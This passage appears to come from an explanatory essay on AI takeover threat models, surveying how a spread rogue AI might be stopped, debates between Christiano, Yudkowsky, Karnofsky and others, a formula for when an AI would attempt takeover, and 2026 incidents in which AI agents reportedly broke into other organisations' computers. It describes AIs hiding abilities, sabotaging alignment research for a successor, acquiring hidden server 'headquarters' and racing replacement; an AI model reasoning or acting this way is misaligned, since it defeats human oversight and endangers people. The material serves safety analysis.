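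A shutdown is much less likely if many people must agree to it. If each of ten governments had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, the chance that all ten would agree is about 11%. Governments influence one another, so the real chance could be much higher, but even a few refusals might let the AI keep running in those countries.

The pauses of 2026 show that companies will sometimes stop voluntarily. Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of trouble, and OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) records that it also temporarily halted training. OpenAI paused training in August, at what it called significant cost, and its largest planned run was still on hold late that month. These decisions suggest that MIRI's essay is too pessimistic in claiming that, without new institutions, there is no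 point at which we should expect people to slow down or take a problematic system offline.

But each company was pausing its own work and didn't need permission from competitors or foreign governments. The pauses are therefore good evidence that a developer might stop a dangerous system it still controlled, but much weaker evidence that the world could agree to shut one down. The share of detections that lead to effective action could be high at first and fall sharply once the AI had spread.

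### If the AI has already spread

The hardest system to stop would be one that had copied itself around the world. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considered what the United States could do alone and at short notice about such an AI if it threatened humanity or the survival of the government. He examined three options:

- detonating nuclear weapons in space, to create an electromagnetic pulse that might disable electronics on the ground;
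- shutting down the global internet, to keep the AI from spreading and coordinating its copies;
- releasing specialised AI tools that would compete with the rogue AI for computing power, or find and delete it.

The electromagnetic pulse might not work, because buildings partly shield the electronics inside them, and nobody could be sure of its effect without trying it. A global attack would probably take hundreds of nuclear detonations. It would also damage the power and communications that people would need to defend themselves, and other nuclear powers might mistake it for the start of a war.

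The internet has no central off switch. Its many overlapping connections belong to organisations in different countries, and a capable AI might find a way around any that people closed. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI. People would still have to remove it from every infected computer and organise this without the internet.

Vermeer thinks the AI tools are more likely to work than the other two options, but they are speculative. To defeat the rogue AI, a tool might need so much independence that people could lose control of it too. But its owners could give it whole data centres, an important advantage over a rogue AI that had to steal computing power.

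Vermeer concludes that existing technical options are unlikely to be reliable, that governments need to plan together before a crisis, and that prevention is therefore extremely important. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, also from 2025, recommends that developers prepare fast, flexible ways to contain an AI, and that companies and governments coordinate better across borders.

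Vermeer deliberately excluded local measures, such as cutting the power to a data centre, from his pessimistic assessment, and he assumed there would be no time to arrange joint action from scratch. Local measures are most useful while an AI is still in a few known places, so their value depends on how quickly people detect it. Switching off the machines in one or two buildings might be enough if people discovered a hostile AI within days, but if it had gone unnoticed for three months, as Claude's earliest break-in did, they couldn't be sure that those buildings held the only copies.

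## What could early transformative systems do?

The AIs that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 were far from superintelligent, and people eventually stopped them. Some researchers expect the first attempts at something worse to be stopped too. They argue that early transformative systems will have only a few routes to catastrophe, each likely to fail, so people will have time to learn from weak systems before facing stronger ones.

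### Weaker systems come first

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this case in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), partly a response to Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*. He accepts that an extraordinarily powerful AI would be disastrous if somebody were magically given one and failed to align it (give it goals compatible with people's). But he argues that developers will build weaker systems first. He expects that by the time an AI could defeat humanity with nanotechnology, other AIs will have either killed people in "more boring ways" or transformed scientific research.

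An AI might try to hide its abilities until it was ready to attack. Christiano thinks training makes this unlikely, because developers constantly adjust their models to do impressive-looking things, which selects against any model that holds back. If he is right, an AI able to invent nanotechnology would have predecessors that openly did something slightly less impressive. The argument is good for abilities that developers train for, but it is weaker for those they don't want a model to have, such as evading their monitoring, and it doesn't apply to an AI's intentions.

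Christiano also expects AI to be very useful before it is catastrophically dangerous. He thinks AIs will get gradually better at improving themselves, mostly by doing research as people do, and that an AI that could double the pace of AI research could also greatly speed up alignment research. *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a forum post that draws on conversations with MIRI staff, instead predicts that slightly superhuman AIs asked to solve alignment would admit they were stumped, visibly get nowhere, be confidently wrong, or secretly work against the people who asked.

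Two of these failures would be obvious. The other two are dangerous only if people can't tell good research from bad, and Christiano believes that in almost every field, checking an idea is much easier than coming up with it. He may be right about most engineering, where a bad design fails a test. It is less clear that people could test a method for aligning a superintelligence before one existed.

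Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people must get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but he denies that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. *Contra Collier on IABIED* defends Yudkowsky and Soares's book against Clara Collier's review, *More Was Possible*. It replies that a weaker AI's failed takeover might provide useful information but no real experience of AIs strong enough to succeed. One commenter thought the underlying disagreement was about whether gradual progress gives people more than one chance.

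People would probably learn more from a failed takeover if the AI behind it closely resembled the first one that could succeed, and if they had longer to study the attempt. Christiano expects AI to go from having large effects on the world to transforming it unrecognisably within years, with "a real chance that it's months". He also thinks AIs could well take over in an abrupt coup that leaves little opportunity to resist.

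William MacAskill, who co-authored the estimates about a century of progress in a decade, makes a less extreme forecast than some. In a comment on the reply to his review, he guesses that once AI fully automates AI research, the field will make three to five years' worth of progress in a year. An ability gap that would take four years to close at today's pace would then take 10 to 16 months. He gives a 10% to 20% chance to a much larger acceleration. A related difficulty, raised in a comment on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, is that developers would have to stop at a system that can do research by itself but isn't yet much more competent than people. Each company would be tempted to go a little further.

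### Hundreds of millions of copies

The argument so far assumes that a system near human level would be too weak to take over. Holden Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022) that AIs with roughly human abilities might take over through numbers alone. He asks readers to imagine a fast-growing population of highly skilled humans, as large as Earth's, trying to bring down our civilisation over the internet from another planet.

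His estimate of the numbers relies on the fact that an AI costs far more to train than to run. It uses a framework from a report by Ajeya Cotra and measures computing power in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. Karnofsky assumes that the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and that each copy needs 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The computing power used in training could then run the AI for:

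10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 317 million years

That is enough for several hundred million copies to work for a year each. Karnofsky estimates that this is over 1,000 times the number of employees at Google or Intel, over 100 times the size of the US armed forces and reserves, and equivalent to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one, so their population might soon reach billions.

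The result depends heavily on how much computing power it takes to run the AI and to train it. Karnofsky assumes that running it takes a tenth of the central estimate in Cotra's report, and that training it takes about ten times the report's central estimate of the computing power available in 2036, around when he supposes the AI arrives.

| FLOP to train | FLOP per second to run one copy | Copies that could run for a year |
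|---|---|---|
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 317 million |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁵ | 32 million |
| 10²⁹ | 10¹⁵ | 3.2 million |
| 10²⁷ | 10¹⁵ | 32,000 |

Karnofsky notes that the report's central assumptions would give an even higher figure than his, but they also imply that human-level AI would arrive later. The table shows the case where it arrives early because developers have found a way to train it with less compute. Unless it also takes less compute to run, its developer would have far fewer copies at first. 32,000 copies would be comparable to the staff of a large company rather than the workforce of a continent, although the AI's owners could add more computers later.

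The calculation understates the copies' labour in one respect, because they could work all 168 hours of the week, about four times as long as an office worker. But a hundred million identical copies would share the same blind spots, and the developer would presumably want to use most of its computers to serve customers.

Karnofsky also stipulates that the AIs all coordinate against humanity, and leaves why they would to later posts. If each AI decided independently, such coordination would be almost impossible. Even if only one copy in a million would report the plan, there would be about 317 informers among 317 million copies. But copies of a single model aren't independent, so perhaps none would inform, or nearly all of them would.

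Even a united population of AIs would initially run on computers that people could switch off. In Cold Takes, Karnofsky suggests the AIs would therefore need a "headquarters", meaning property and servers that people couldn't easily shut down. Human allies might rent these for them, or the AIs might make a company's server farm appear to be working normally while they used it for their own purposes. Until they were ready, they would mostly behave themselves, like a population before a revolution. Karnofsky expects some warning signs, but notes that people can go from not fighting to fighting very quickly once they see a chance to win together.

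Limiting the number of AIs wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. If people ran human-level AI on only a tiny fraction of the world's computers, the rest would be what Carl Shulman, who writes about AI risk, calls "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One escaped AI could hack or rent some of these machines and multiply with little competition.

Karnofsky's numbers are good evidence that an early system could do an enormous amount of intellectual work without being superintelligent, but much weaker evidence that it could take over. In his scenario, the AIs still have to get a headquarters, allies and military equipment, and extra copies don't make factories or experiments run faster. The copies would need to acquire much less if people had already put AIs in charge of weapons and robots.

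### When would an AI take the risk?

An AI with some chance of taking over would still have to decide whether to try. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes between an AI that could take over easily by many routes and one that has only a few, risky routes. An AI that was almost certain to succeed would lose little by trying, so even a mild preference for power might be enough to motivate it. An AI with only a few risky routes would have to weigh an attempt against what it could get by cooperating.

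Suppose the AI's chance of success is p, and that, by its own standards, winning is worth W, failing is worth F and cooperating is worth C. It should attempt a takeover if:

p × W + (1 − p) × F > C

If winning is worth 100, failing 0 and cooperating 30, the AI needs more than a 30% chance of success. The table shows how this threshold changes with the AI's circumstances.

| Situation | W | F | C | Chance of success needed |
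|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 100 | 0 | 30 | 30% |
| The AI expects people to replace it soon | 100 | 0 | 5 | 5% |
| Failure is worse than being switched off | 100 | −50 | 30 | 53% |
| People offer the AI more for cooperating | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% |

Individual barriers look more useful under this formula than they did in the example of ten routes. Suppose a barrier lowers the AI's chance of success from 35% to 25%. If the AI is certain to try either way, the chance of a takeover falls by only ten percentage points. But if the AI tries only when its chance of success is at least 30%, the barrier stops it from trying, and the chance of a takeover falls from 35% to zero. A modest barrier could therefore be a binding constraint on an AI whose chance of success is just above its threshold. It wouldn't deter an AI that expected imminent replacement and needed only a 5% chance.

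Barriers also reduce the danger by a larger share when an AI has fewer routes to catastrophe. An AI with three independent routes, each with a 10% chance of success, would have a 27% chance of succeeding at least once if it could try them all. Blocking two would reduce this to 10%. If an AI had ten independent routes with a 20% chance each, blocking two would only reduce its overall chance from 89% to 83%.

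This is one reason people who expect a period of weaker systems tend to favour many partial measures. MacAskill puts the risk of AI takeover at perhaps 1% to 40% and recommends an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, including ways to slow down an explosion in AI progress. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), says that most people in AI safety, himself included, want the least bad incremental solutions and see a "5 or 15 or 30 percent" chance of AI turning catastrophically against humanity. A commenter who disagreed with MacAskill doubted that such measures would bring the risk below 50%. None of these figures comes from a calculation, but the disagreement makes sense if MacAskill is picturing an AI with three routes to catastrophe and the commenter is picturing one with ten.

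*I enjoyed most of IABIED*, another sympathetic but critical review of the book, also prefers incremental measures. But it warns that AIs which are "not wildly superintelligent" already pose a substantial risk, so having few routes to catastrophe doesn't mean they are safe.

MacAskill mentions making deals with misaligned AIs as one way to gain time, which amounts to raising C. The reply to his review argues that this would work only while the AI was weak, because an AI has no incentive to keep its promises once it can take over, and few AIs would value promise-keeping for its own sake. Seizing control might eventually be the safer choice even for a cautious AI, because humans left in charge could build a bolder AI that threatens it.

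These objections are convincing for a superintelligence. But a deal could still change the decision of an early system with a 10% chance of success, if the system believed people would honour it. The formula also assumes that the AI knows its own chances. An AI that believed it had a 40% chance when it had 5% would make an attempt that almost certainly failed. People might be hurt, but they would learn that the system was hostile.

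### Waiting, or leaving it to a successor

An early AI might prefer to wait until it was stronger. Suppose it has a 10% chance of success now and would have a 50% chance in a year, but its developers may replace it first. If replacement is 70% likely and the AI counts it as failure, waiting gives it a 15% chance overall, which is better than acting now. If replacement is 90% likely, that chance falls to 5%, and the AI has better odds if it acts now.

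Replacing models often would therefore push hostile ones into early attempts that usually fail. This is better than facing a single strong attempt, but only if people learn from the failures. If ten models in turn each made an independent attempt with a 10% chance of success, there would be a 65% chance that at least one succeeded.

But an AI that expects its successor to share its goals loses nothing by being replaced, because the successor will have the 50% chance instead. It might cooperate until it is replaced while secretly helping to pass its goals on, for example by deliberately doing bad alignment research. This sabotage would be harder to notice than an attempted takeover, since bad research is common and usually unintentional.

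But an early AI might not know what its successor wanted. Christiano expects the first powerful systems to be too messy for AIs to understand one another by reading their code. They would have to judge one another by behaviour, using the same kinds of tools as people. An AI that wanted a loyal successor would then have its own alignment problem, which it would have to solve in secret.

### Defenders get AI too

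People wouldn't have to face early systems with today's technology. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made this point in a 2025 essay, *My response to AI 2027*. In one ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a fictional company called OpenBrain wrongly believes it has solved alignment, and its AIs later wipe out humanity with a biological weapon.

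Buterin says his own timelines are longer, but he argues within the scenario's assumptions. He writes that if the world's strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit the world's buildings with sensors and air filters by then. He would rather make everybody harder to harm than have one dominant power hunt for every threat, partly because a powerful AI could take over a central defence system and use it to attack. He also wants people to have AIs that run on their own devices and are loyal to them. Even with these defences, he thinks a biological war with AI would be extremely dangerous.

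Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that building one dominant AI isn't the only way forward, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the one in his scenario. But he doubts the defences would arrive in time. Companies might merge, leaving no independent rival. A rival that took the time to make its AI trustworthy might fall more than three months behind, and he fears AIs six months behind would lose to the leader.

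Tom Davidson, who also studies rapid AI progress, replied that six months matters little when both sides need years to build things. If an attack and a defence each took three years to prepare, a defender who started six months late would be five-sixths finished when the attacker was ready. This argument works well for routes to catastrophe that need an army of robots or an industry, but poorly for an attack on existing computer networks, which might be over before the defender had caught up.

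Trust is a harder problem than speed. If every leading AI were hostile, people would be asking hostile systems to build their defences. Kokotajlo imagines OpenBrain's AIs appearing to work hard on defensive projects while neglecting the few that would stop them. Davidson suggests asking human experts to compile their own list of the 50 most promising projects. If the AIs' list left out an excellent project that the experts had included, the developers could become suspicious and train the AIs not to hold back.

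Kokotajlo compared this to the public's relationship with OpenAI. Outside experts could list ten good ways to keep the company from acquiring too much power, and he thinks OpenAI might be doing none of them. But nobody would treat this as proof of bad intentions, because people disagree about what the company should do. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, replied that a developer's staff have far more power over their AI than a few nonprofits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo conceded that things would be different if everyone at OpenBrain distrusted the AI, but in his scenario the leadership trusts it.

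Yudkowsky objected that defensive AI doesn't seem to arrive first in practice. He asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of chatbot-induced delusions before the delusions appeared. That is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks defences will appear automatically. But Hugging Face was already using a language model that flagged the attack by OpenAI's agents. Defenders can evidently adopt AI in time when they have an ordinary commercial reason to, but nobody has a comparable reason to fit air filters against an attack that has never happened.

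Rival AIs might also make deals with each other instead of with people. Finnveden expects several misaligned superintelligences to cooperate, overthrow humanity and divide what they gain. Another participant suggested that one of them might do better by siding with humans against the rest, perhaps in return for 80% of everything. A third replied that people couldn't verify or enforce a bargain with a superintelligence, because the AI could give them faulty tools for checking whether it was complying.

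Most of these replies are about superintelligences, and Buterin's case is stronger for early systems. People would have a better chance of understanding the defences an early AI proposed, and a trustworthy system slightly behind the leader might still be able to counter it. Another of Kokotajlo's readers observed that AIs would have to keep people from discovering how to evaluate alignment, and that this could seriously constrain AIs that were only somewhat superhuman. Work on defences and better alignment tests would therefore be most valuable before the strongest systems arrive.

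### Where systems stood in October 2026

The most widely used measure of how much AIs can do alone is METR's time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The horizon was about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released in 2023) and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, it was at least 16 hours. METR says its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons longer than 16 hours, so the chart no longer shows how capable the strongest models are.

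An AI with only a 50% chance of finishing each task would be at a serious disadvantage in a takeover. A plan made up of five 16-hour tasks, each dependent on the one before and with no retries, would succeed about 3% of the time. But UK AISI and Anthropic both estimated in 2026 that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, a 16-hour horizon would grow to 160 hours, about a working month, in a little over a year. METR's tasks mostly involve software, so they measure very little of what an AI would need to do with people or machinery.

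The break-ins of 2026 suggest that computer networks will be among the first routes to catastrophe open to early systems, well before any that require factories or laboratories. But breaking into a network falls far short of controlling a country. An early system would also have trouble improving itself in secret if it still needed people to catch its mistakes, because the people best able to correct its work would also be the most likely to notice its purpose.
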